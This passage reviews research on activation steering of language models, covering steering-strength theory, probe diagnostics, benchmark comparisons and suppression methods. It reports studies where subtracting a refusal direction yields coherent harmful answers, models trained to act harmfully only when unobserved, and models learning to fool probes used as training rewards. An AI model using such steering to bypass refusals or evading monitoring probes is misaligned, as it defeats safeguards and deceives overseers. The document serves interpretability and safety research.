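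These approximations hold only for small pushes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses pushes of any size using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The paper divides the vocabulary into concepts that share no tokens. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the context. The model stores one vector per context and converts it to logits with a single matrix, so there are no later layers and no normalisation. The paper also assumes that the trained model's probabilities are exactly right and that the steering vector is a mean difference.

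Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$ is the average log-probability of token $z$ in the contexts with the concept, minus its average log-probability in the contexts without the concept. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

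As $\alpha$ increases, a token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises with $\alpha$ because probability shifts towards tokens with a high $M$. Once the average passes a token's $M$, increasing $\alpha$ further makes that token less likely. In the invented example below, the target concept is anger, and $M$ is 1 for "angry", 2 for "furious" and −1 for "calm".

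| $\alpha$ | "angry" | "furious" | "calm" | Both anger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 49% | 51% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 9% | 91% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 97.6% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "angry" rises and then falls, but the total for both anger words only rises, along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. The tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability, those with the lowest keep losing it, and every other token peaks at some strength. If a concept contains none of these extreme tokens, their formula gives it a probability that approaches zero at large strengths in either direction, although they describe it as returning to its unsteered value.

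The theory therefore predicts that the more of a mean difference you subtract, the less likely the target concept becomes. Alignment can't be negative in this model, because every token of the concept has a higher $M$ than every other token. If subtraction makes a behaviour more common in a real language model, the cause must involve something the theory leaves out, such as later layers, contexts that mix several concepts, or a direction other than the mean difference.

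In the same analysis, steering with small $\alpha$ raises the model's cross-entropy (its average prediction error on text) by $\alpha^2$ times half the variance of $M$, averaged over contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall. This follows from assuming perfect training, since a model that already makes the best possible predictions can only get worse. A small amount of steering could slightly improve a real model's predictions on text unlike its training data.

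They also prove that in real transformers with normalisation, the logits at very large strengths depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This is the limit of the calculation with $r$ and $\alpha$. Increasing the strength further does no more damage, and the cross-entropy levels off.

### How well experiments match the theory

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts including joy, evil and medicine. Cross-entropy matched the predictions well. On a million tokens of web text, it followed a U shape around zero steering strength and flattened at large strengths in every model.

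The probabilities of individual tokens also changed largely as predicted. As steering strength increased, most of those plotted rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. Most of the tokens that came to dominate were related to the concept when steering was applied at middle or late layers, but often not when it was applied at early layers. When the researchers subtracted the vector at a strength of 200, none of the most likely tokens plotted was related to the concept. The theory implies that the prompt would also have almost no influence at that strength, so suppressing the concept this way is useless in practice.

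The results for whole concepts were less regular. For each strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the curves as mostly S-shaped, and cleaner for joy than for lying. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely output and the concept faded from the text. The curve for "evil" in Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from the judge counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter instruction removed most of it.

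The original instruction required the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. A model that repeats "murderous" would therefore count as evil, so the curve can keep rising after the text becomes incoherent. Researchers who score how well a response expresses a trait, or who count only coherent responses, tend to find that the curve falls at high strength.

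### The angle and the length of an activation

Adding a vector changes both the direction in which an activation points and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two. They describe an activation by its length $r$ and its cosine $c$ with the steering direction. To change that cosine to a chosen value $\gamma$, one has to add the vector at strength

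$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1 - c^2}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

If an activation of norm $r$ starts at right angles to the steering vector, adding a push of length 0.31$r$ along the vector raises the cosine similarity between the two to 0.3. A push of 0.98$r$ raises it to 0.7, and a push of 7$r$ raises it to 0.99.

The formula also shows that a fixed push turns a short activation further than a long one, so the same $\alpha$ can be weak for one token and strong for another. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of activation length was 6–9% of the average in the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of a prompt often has a much longer activation than the rest, so the same push barely turns it.

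The tests covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used two sets of texts labelled for sentiment, one for truthfulness and one for toxicity. Linear probes detected these properties about as well after every activation was rescaled to length one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy on one of the sentiment sets fell only from 92.5% to 92.4%. A probe that used only the activation's length got 53.4%, close to chance.

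They measured the effect of each part by setting every token's cosine with the mean difference to a target value and choosing the new length separately. The table shows the change in the task score and in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and doubling it is like doubling the number of equally likely next tokens.

| Target cosine | Task gain, original length | Perplexity ratio, original length | Task gain, 20% longer | Perplexity ratio, 20% longer |
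|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 | 1.10 | +0.8 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | 1.71 | +6.0 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | 7.98 | +7.3 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | 151.8 | +4.8 | 83.5 |

*Task gains are in percentage points. Perplexity ratios compare steered with unsteered models. Both are averages over models and datasets.*

Most of the gain was reached by a cosine of 0.3. Raising the cosine to 0.5 added less than a point at the original length and made perplexity almost five times as high. At 0.7, about half of the gain was lost. One of the four tasks, toxicity, is a suppression task because it rewards non-toxic text, but these averages don't show its curve separately.

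Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability. Their evidence is stronger for the claim about angle. Extra length reduced perplexity substantially only at high cosines, and a model is no more usable when its perplexity has risen 83-fold than when it has risen 152-fold. When they added a fixed vector, restoring the original length afterwards hardly changed the results.

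One proposed explanation is that a longer activation has room for both the concept and the rest of the context. But normalisation removes the extra length before the activation reaches the next attention heads. The length can matter only later, when layers add their outputs to the residual stream, because an output of a given size changes a longer activation's direction less. The experiments don't test either explanation.

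Another of their experiments confirms that text quality depends on the part of the activation at right angles to the steering direction. They rotated that part by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) without changing the activation's length or its cosine with the steering direction, and perplexity rose by 22–23%.

### Measured curves for traits and formats

Bas and Novak (2025) report the broadest set of measured curves in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, an earlier version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score each response for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. Averaged over all trials, relevance was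 44 out of 100 and coherence 49, compared with about 80 and 88 when the researchers instead asked a model to adopt the trait.

Stronger steering helped with a minority of behaviours, mostly those involving format or style. The paper is less clear about other differences between kinds of behaviour. It says personality traits peak lower than stock characters such as pirates, but elsewhere reports a higher average score for personality traits (90.8 against 67.1).

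Bas and Novak also found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher strengths, which they attribute to the stability of larger samples. A larger sample leaves less random noise in the mean difference, so less of the steering disturbs the model without benefit. But because noise adds length, a larger sample also makes the vector shorter. The same numerical strength then changes the activations less, which could partly explain why the best strength was higher.

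As steering strength increases, coherence can decline differently when steering suppresses a trait than when it promotes one. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence in both directions, but earlier and more steeply when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Suppression initially moves the model towards neutral responses, which it produces all the time, while amplification moves it towards extreme ones. In contrast, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports the same limit in both directions, with steered models writing coherently at strengths between −0.4 and 0.4 and producing gibberish beyond that. The limit is low partly because the experimenters added a vector at every layer, so the effects accumulated.

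Damage from steering can appear in different measures of text quality. When Herbster and colleagues added a fixed vector for honesty, high strengths made the text less probable under the unsteered model but left its length about the same. With the vector for compassion, responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. The two selective methods, which moved only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary, produced compassionate responses that were no longer than the normal ones.

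Output format can change much more abruptly, as it did when Galeone and colleagues steered against code-block marks. A smooth change in logits can produce such a switch if the model always writes the most likely token. Suppose the mark's logit starts 5 above that of the opening brace, and each unit of steering strength $\alpha$ reduces the gap by 2. The model writes the mark until $\alpha = 2.5$ and the brace after that. A format can also depend on a single token at the start of the answer, whereas a personality trait has to last through hundreds of tokens while the text stays coherent.

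### When broken text looks like suppression

If researchers count only coherent responses as showing a behaviour, its measured rate is a product:

$$P(\text{behaviour and coherent}) = P(\text{coherent}) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{coherent})$$

Steering can lower the first factor while leaving the second unchanged or raising it. In the invented example below, an experimenter subtracts a refusal direction and collects 100 responses at each strength.

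| Strength | Refuses | Complies | Broken text | Refusals among all responses | Refusals among coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Moderate | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 67% |
| High | 12 | 3 | 85 | 12% | 80% |

Among responses that make sense, the model refuses as often at high steering strength as it does without steering. The refusal rate across all responses is much lower only because incoherent responses don't count as refusals.

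In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B to answer harmful requests that it normally refuses. The model gave coherent harmful answers to 0.3% of 313 requests at steering strength 1, 8.6% at strength 2 and 37.4% at strength 2.5. The rate then fell to 12.8% at strength 3 and to zero at strength 5.

Harmful answers were rare at both ends of the curve, but for different reasons. At strength 1, the model still behaved almost normally, and all 313 responses were coherent, with an average coherence score of 94 out of 100. At strength 5, only four responses were coherent, and the average score was 4. Cao and colleagues warn that the drop in harmful answers at high strengths doesn't mean the model had become safe again. They tested only five strengths, so harmful answers could peak anywhere between 2 and 3.

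By their counts, 40 of the 63 coherent responses at strength 3 were harmful (63%), compared with 0.3% at strength 1. Coherent responses were therefore far more likely to be harmful at strength 3 than at strength 1, even though the overall rate of harmful responses had dropped by two thirds since strength 2.5.

Looking only at coherent responses can bias the results, because steering affects which responses are coherent. The model may stay coherent mainly on short or easy requests, or on requests where the behaviour was already unusually likely. Comparing the same requests with and without steering reduces this problem, but no comparison would be reliable with only four coherent responses.

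The direction of the scoring error depends on how the scoring rule treats broken text. A judge who looks only for harm will count gibberish as safe, and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" will count it as suppressed refusal. The permissive rule that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used has the opposite bias.

### When both signs change a behaviour in the same way

If a direction controls a behaviour, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, at least for small pushes. Let $f(\alpha)$ be the rate of the behaviour at strength $\alpha$. The change can be split into a part that reverses with the sign of the push and a part that doesn't:

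$$\text{directional part} = \frac{f(\alpha) - f(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{shared part} = \frac{f(\alpha) + f(-\alpha)}{2} - f(0)$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30% of responses without steering, 20% after adding the vector and 10% after subtracting it. The directional part is 5 percentage points and the shared part is −15. Subtraction lowers the rate by 20 points, but 15 of them come from the shared part, which occurs whether the vector is added or subtracted. An experimenter who tried only subtraction would attribute all 20 to the direction.

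When adding and subtracting a direction both lower a behaviour, general disruption is the usual explanation, because most behaviours depend on organised processing. Both changes can also raise a behaviour, as with the SAE feature in *Emotion steering moves cheat*. This can happen if each change disrupts processing that normally restrains the behaviour. A coherence score can miss this damage, because a model can lose that restraint and still write fluently.

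A shared change can occur even when the direction is right. In the example with anger words, the direction controls anger perfectly, yet "angry" is less likely at both −1 and 6 than without steering. At 6, "furious" has replaced it. A limit on the rate can also create a shared change. If a model refuses 95% of requests, adding a refusal direction can raise that by at most 5 points, while subtracting it could lower it by 35. The shared change is then the average of the two, −15 points, without any disruption.

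Reducing the strength helps separate direction from disruption, because the directional part shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$ and the shared part in proportion to $\alpha^2$. At a quarter of the strength in the first example, the directional part would be about 1.3 points and the shared part about −0.9, so the two signs would begin to have opposite effects. But detecting a directional part that small would take roughly 2,700 responses for each sign.

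## Tests that identify the cause of a failure, and interventions to try instead

The model's output rarely shows why steering against a probe direction failed. The probe may have learned a confound, later layers may cancel the change or be unaffected by it, or another direction may produce the behaviour. Six tests can distinguish most of these causes. The first needs only recorded activations, so researchers can run it before any steering.

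Researchers should also check the steering code. Kirin confirmed that adding a vector at zero strength reproduced the model's normal output exactly, and that the effect of adding it at higher strengths grew with the strength, reached the output and lasted about 32 tokens. Without such checks, researchers can blame the direction for a failure caused by adding the vector at the wrong layer.

### Six tests and what their results suggest

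| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold out whole conditions when testing the probe | AUROC falls towards 0.5 | The probe recognises the prompts, not the behaviour |
| 2. Compare with random directions at equal side effect | No better than random | Later layers hardly use the direction, or the push is too weak |
| 3. Run both signs over a range of strengths | Both signs change the behaviour the same way | Disruption, or a rate already near its limit |
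| | The rate falls, but not among coherent responses | Broken text |
| 4. Project the direction out | The behaviour increases | Zero is the wrong target, or the direction contains a confound |
| | The behaviour continues | The direction is unnecessary, or something replaces it |
| 5. Retrain a probe on the edited activations | AUROC stays high | Other directions at that layer carry the information |
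| 6. Read the activations again at later layers | The push shrinks towards zero | Later layers cancel it |
| | The push remains but has no effect | Later layers do not use it |

The cheating probe in *Emotion steering moves cheat* failed the first test. A stricter test is to compare responses to the same prompt. Kirin trained a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether an answer would be correct. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, a result that question difficulty can't explain. But a simple classifier that used only the words reached 75%, so the probe may have detected little that wasn't already in the text.

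The second test requires pushes with the same side effect. For small pushes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$ on neutral text grows with the square of the strength, so the strength that gives a chosen divergence is

$$\alpha_{\text{matched}} = \alpha \sqrt{\frac{K_{\text{chosen}}}{K_{\text{measured}}}}$$

If a random direction has a divergence of 0.01 at strength 4 and the probe direction has 0.04, the random direction needs a strength of 8 to match it. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) also compares steering methods at a matched shift in the output. Twenty random directions are a reasonable minimum, since a useless direction would beat all twenty only about 5% of the time. The comparison should also include the mean difference, because if steering with it works, the layer and the prompts are suitable for steering.

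To choose the range of strengths for the third test, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates or no longer depends on the prompt. The best strength should be lower than that and keep the loss of text quality within a set limit.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a clear failure of this test. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues trained models to choose harmful actions in role-playing scenarios, but only when the prompt implied that nobody was watching. Both adding and subtracting a mean-difference vector made such a model choose the harmful action on prompts where it normally behaved well. The vector therefore did not represent a single direction from good behaviour to bad.

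Researchers who project out the direction, which sets the activation's component along it to zero, should also try setting that component to its average on inputs that don't produce the behaviour. If only the second edit suppresses the behaviour, zero was the wrong value. Retraining a probe on the edited activations then shows whether information about the behaviour is still linearly decodable, but not whether the model uses it.

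The last test compares steered and unsteered activations layer by layer, and both runs must use the same text. New probes at the later layers can also show whether information about the behaviour has returned.

### An invented case

Suppose a model agrees with false claims on 60% of 400 prompts. A probe at layer 15 detects the agreement with an AUROC of 0.97, but subtracting the probe's direction at strength 4 lowers the rate only to 58%. These numbers and the results below are invented.

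| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole topics | AUROC 0.93 |
| Change in agreement at equal side effect | Probe direction −2 points, 20 random directions −3 to +3, mean difference −19 |
| Both signs at strength 4 | 58% after subtracting, 61% after adding |
| Subtract at strength 16 | 52% of responses are coherent, and 31% are coherent and agree |
| Project out the probe direction | 59% agree |
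| Retrain the probe at layer 15 | AUROC 0.94 |
| Compare activations at layer 20 | 95% of the push remains |

The probe detects agreement on new topics, so it hasn't just learned the topics. Steering against its direction reduces agreement no more than steering against random directions, and stronger steering only makes the text incoherent. At strength 16, the model still agrees in 31 of 52 coherent responses (60%). Later layers don't cancel the steering, since most of the change remains at layer 20. The best diagnosis is that the direction detects agreement but later layers hardly use it.

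A redundant direction could also explain the results of the projection and the retrained probe. But if the probe direction could produce agreement by itself, adding it should make the model agree on prompts where it normally disagrees. Here, adding it raised the agreement rate by only one percentage point.

The mean difference is the obvious direction to try next. Suppose projecting it out at layer 15 cuts agreement to 22%, and new linear probes score at chance at layer 15 but 0.85 at layer 20. Two explanations fit these results equally well. The edited activations may still encode agreement in a nonlinear form that later layers convert into a linear one, or later layers may recompute it from the user's claim. Training a small neural network on the edited activations wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because the network could also compute the answer from the claim. Editing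 several layers might help in either case.

### How the methods rank on AxBench

The largest comparison of alternatives is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests the same methods on both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained the supervised methods on up to 144 examples per concept. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. *AxBench* chose the steering strength for each concept using half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

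| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a small trained change to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
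| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

*Averages over both models and both layers.*

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Likewise, in the two SAE rows, choosing features by AUROC greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

A vector trained to steer can also fail, as the last row shows. ReFT-r1, which was trained with a combined objective for detection and steering, did far better. During training, it scales its steering vector by the strongest detection scores in the text, and a penalty keeps the other scores low.

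AxBench tested adding concepts, not suppressing them. Many of the concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which tend to be about particular words rather than broad behaviours. The ranking is therefore a reason to try prompting or a trained intervention, but it doesn't predict how well either will suppress a behaviour.

Later work has mostly improved the scores of SAEs and trained vectors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to the input from features that affect the output, and steers with the latter. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the features that measurably affected the output. They report steering scores close to LoRA's but below prompting's. Their selection favours concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, so their scores aren't fully comparable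 with LoRA's original score.

Prompting has remained the best-performing method in these comparisons. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, almost exactly the original result for that model.

### Removing confounds from the mean difference

If the tests suggest that the mean difference contains a confound, cleaning it may help more than replacing it. Whitening removes the directions that vary most within each class, at the risk of removing the cause. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* instead uses texts about other concepts to decide what to remove. It measures every activation from the average of all the class averages, $\mu$, and computes

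$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar{S}_{\text{others}}, \qquad v = P\,(\bar{h}_{\text{target}} - \mu)$$

$S$ measures how far a class's activations spread from $\mu$ in each direction, including how far the class average is from $\mu$. $P$ keeps only the $k$ directions in which $A$ is largest, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other classes.

For example, suppose the target's spread is 3 along the concept and 4 along a topic, while the other classes' average spread is 0.5 along the concept and 5 along the topic. With $r = 1$, the concept scores 2.5 and the topic scores −1, so the method keeps the concept and can discard the topic. But a writing quirk found only in the target's texts, with a spread of 2 there and 0 in the other classes, would score 2, and the method could keep it too.

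The researchers tested the method by adding a topic confound to the data for ten AxBench concepts, so that about 90% of the examples were on one topic. Without the projection, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.85, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score was 0.543. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

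The method beat the other steering methods on all four sets of tasks in all three models. On AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84, against 0.48 for the ordinary mean difference and 1.03 for prompting. Prompting also scored higher than the method on AxBench in the other two models, but lower on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Twenty-three human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the automatic judge.

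The unsteered models scored 0.15 to 0.17 on AxBench in this study. This suggests that the probe's original score of 0.098 may represent no useful steering, although this study used a different judge and response length limit from the original benchmark.

The advantage also lasted through longer conversations. After 20 turns, 80% of Qwen3-8B's replies were still fluent and on the concept, compared with 10% for the mean difference and 71% for a system prompt. These experiments also added concepts, so a researcher who wanted to suppress one would need to test subtraction and removal separately.

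### Training a vector to suppress a behaviour

A more direct approach is to train the vector on the suppression task itself. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, train one vector $w$ for both adding and removing a concept. When the model runs with the vector added, training makes a response with the concept more likely than an ordinary response. The preference is the opposite when the model runs with the concept removed by

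$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\ w \cdot h)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If $w$ has length one, this changes a component of 9 to 0 but leaves a component of −2 unchanged. The target is still zero, but training here includes the removal, so it can find a direction for which zero works. An ordinary probe is trained without the removal.

The method, called RePS, narrowed the gap with prompting when adding concepts. When suppressing them, it matched ordinary language-model training on Gemma-2 and beat it on the larger Gemma-3 models. It also remained effective against prompts designed to override the suppression, whereas a written instruction often failed against them.

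The single-example study optimises a vector to make a chosen piece of text more or less likely. On one of Clymer and colleagues' models, its best vector worked with both signs:

| Intervention | Normal choice | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Benign | 93.4% |
| Subtract | Harmful | 83.4% |
| Subtract | Benign | 1.1% |
| Add | Harmful | 15.9% |

The first two rows show the intended effects. They come from the best of several vectors on one model, with only two possible answers, and performance varied with the training example used. A new vector therefore needs testing on separate validation prompts before anyone relies on it.

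Another experiment shows why the target text matters. When Gemma-2-2B-it has to continue from a false statement, such as that Einstein is best known as a musician, it often writes "Just kidding!" and corrects itself. The optimised vectors removed this phrase from every response, but the model still switched to correct information, without warning.

Suppressing a model's default habits may be harder than adding a style. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered responses towards six levels on a scale of learning tasks, from remembering to creating. Every method scored below 0.51 out of 2 on remembering, while the best method scored 0.95 on understanding. The paper attributes the low remembering scores to the need to suppress the model's tendency to elaborate. This result covers one level of one scale, so it's weak evidence about suppression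 in general.

### Setting the strength for each token

If a fixed push is too strong for some tokens and too weak for others, the strength can depend on the activation. For a linear probe, the smallest edit that brings a score of $w \cdot h + b$ down to a threshold $t$ is

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\ w \cdot h + b - t)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $b = t = 0$, this is the removal step in RePS. *LiSeCo* (2024) also computes an edit from the current activation. It solves a constrained optimisation problem and guarantees that the edited activation lies in the permitted region. In experiments, it steered toxicity, sentiment and output language while maintaining text quality.

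The guarantee covers the probe's score but not the behaviour. The smallest edit is also parallel to the probe's weight vector, so it has the same weaknesses as that vector. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the edit would hardly change the coordinate that drove the behaviour.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several other rules for when and how strongly to steer. One promotes a concept more strongly when the current activation scores low on a probe. Another tries a push at each token and steers weakly if the next-token probabilities hardly change. Prefix steering pushes only at the last prompt token and perhaps the first few generated tokens, which limits the damage, but the behaviour may return in later text.

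These rules are hard to compare if one steers more tokens than another, so *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) has every method steer the same number of tokens and varies only which ones. One of its rules chooses the tokens least aligned with the desired feature, and a second also takes earlier tokens into account.

When later layers cancel a push, adjusting it from layer to layer makes more sense than choosing different tokens. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) sets a target component along the probe direction for each layer, scaled to the length of that layer's activations, and corrects departures from the target. This could keep the push from fading, but it can't help if later layers never use the direction.

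### Whether steering preserves related behaviours

Even when steering suppresses the target behaviour, it may also affect behaviours the experimenter wanted to keep. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé examined this using excessive refusal, where a model declines harmless questions that sound dangerous. They tested whether the steered model kept its general ability and whether it still refused harmful requests, both normally and under adversarial prompts.

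Across five methods and four models, steering usually reduced excessive refusal, including on a second set of questions. Most methods largely preserved general ability and refusals of ordinary harmful requests. But the models became easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts, even with vectors designed to preserve appropriate refusal, and a test on ordinary harmful requests would have missed this.

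Steering with probe weights reduced excessive refusal about as well as steering with mean differences did. Probe directions can therefore work for suppression, and the AxBench ranking doesn't hold for every behaviour.

### When changing the direction does not help

A better direction may not exist. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently made his looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, answer more questions correctly. He tried the probe's weights, the mean difference, a version of the weights scaled to the size of the activations, the gradient of a probe's score and three trained adapters.

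The tests were too small to rule out useful effects, with only 6 to 12 tasks in most comparisons. With the adapter trained by reinforcement learning, the model got 23 of 48 responses right when steered along the tested direction, 22 when steered along a random direction, and 21 without steering. The steering also changed the activations very little. At the highest strength, a direction of length one changed them by only about 0.0003 per coordinate, although the scaled version reached 0.016.

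Kirin also tried fine-tuning the model to link adding a direction with correct answers and subtracting it with wrong ones. Adding the direction afterwards changed accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 5.0. His best guess is that nothing in the model's original training connects these directions to success. Adding the same direction for every question may also be a poor way to improve accuracy, since different questions require different calculations.

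### Keeping the probe as a detector

A probe that passes the held-out test but fails the steering tests can still trigger other interventions, such as withholding an answer, requesting human review or trying again with a different prompt. It can also trigger a steering vector obtained some other way. *PIXEL* (2025) describes one such method, FairSteer, which adds a debiasing vector only when it detects a biased representation.

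Abstention was among the uses that worked for Kirin. When the system accepted only the 70% of logic answers that the probe scored highest, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when it used features such as length and token confidence. This probe read the reasoning up to the final-answer line, and that reasoning often already stated the conclusion. A probe on the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable once the system could compare several finished answers. The main advantage of this early probe is that it gives an earlier warning.

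False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. On AxBench, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was about 0.91 when half the texts were positive. It fell to between 0.68 and 0.73 when only about 1% were. If 100 of 10,000 responses contain a behaviour, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the others, reviewers would receive 585 responses, 495 of them false alarms. A weak probe, such as the one for overthinking in Liu's medical study, would do worse.

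Detection is preferable when false alarms do little harm and the system can act before the behaviour does damage. If a probe detects cheating code after the model has written it, the system can still stop the code from running, but detection is too late once an agent has deleted a file. Where abstaining is an acceptable response, Sadeghi and Becker's results on obscure facts suggest that steering towards it is another option.

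Using the probe only as a detector does not change the model's tendency to produce the behaviour. The probe also needs retesting after further training, which can move activations along the probe direction and even reverse the sign of a score. Kirin adds that a model optimised against a probe can learn to fool it, so developers who use the score as a training reward can no longer rely on it as an independent check.
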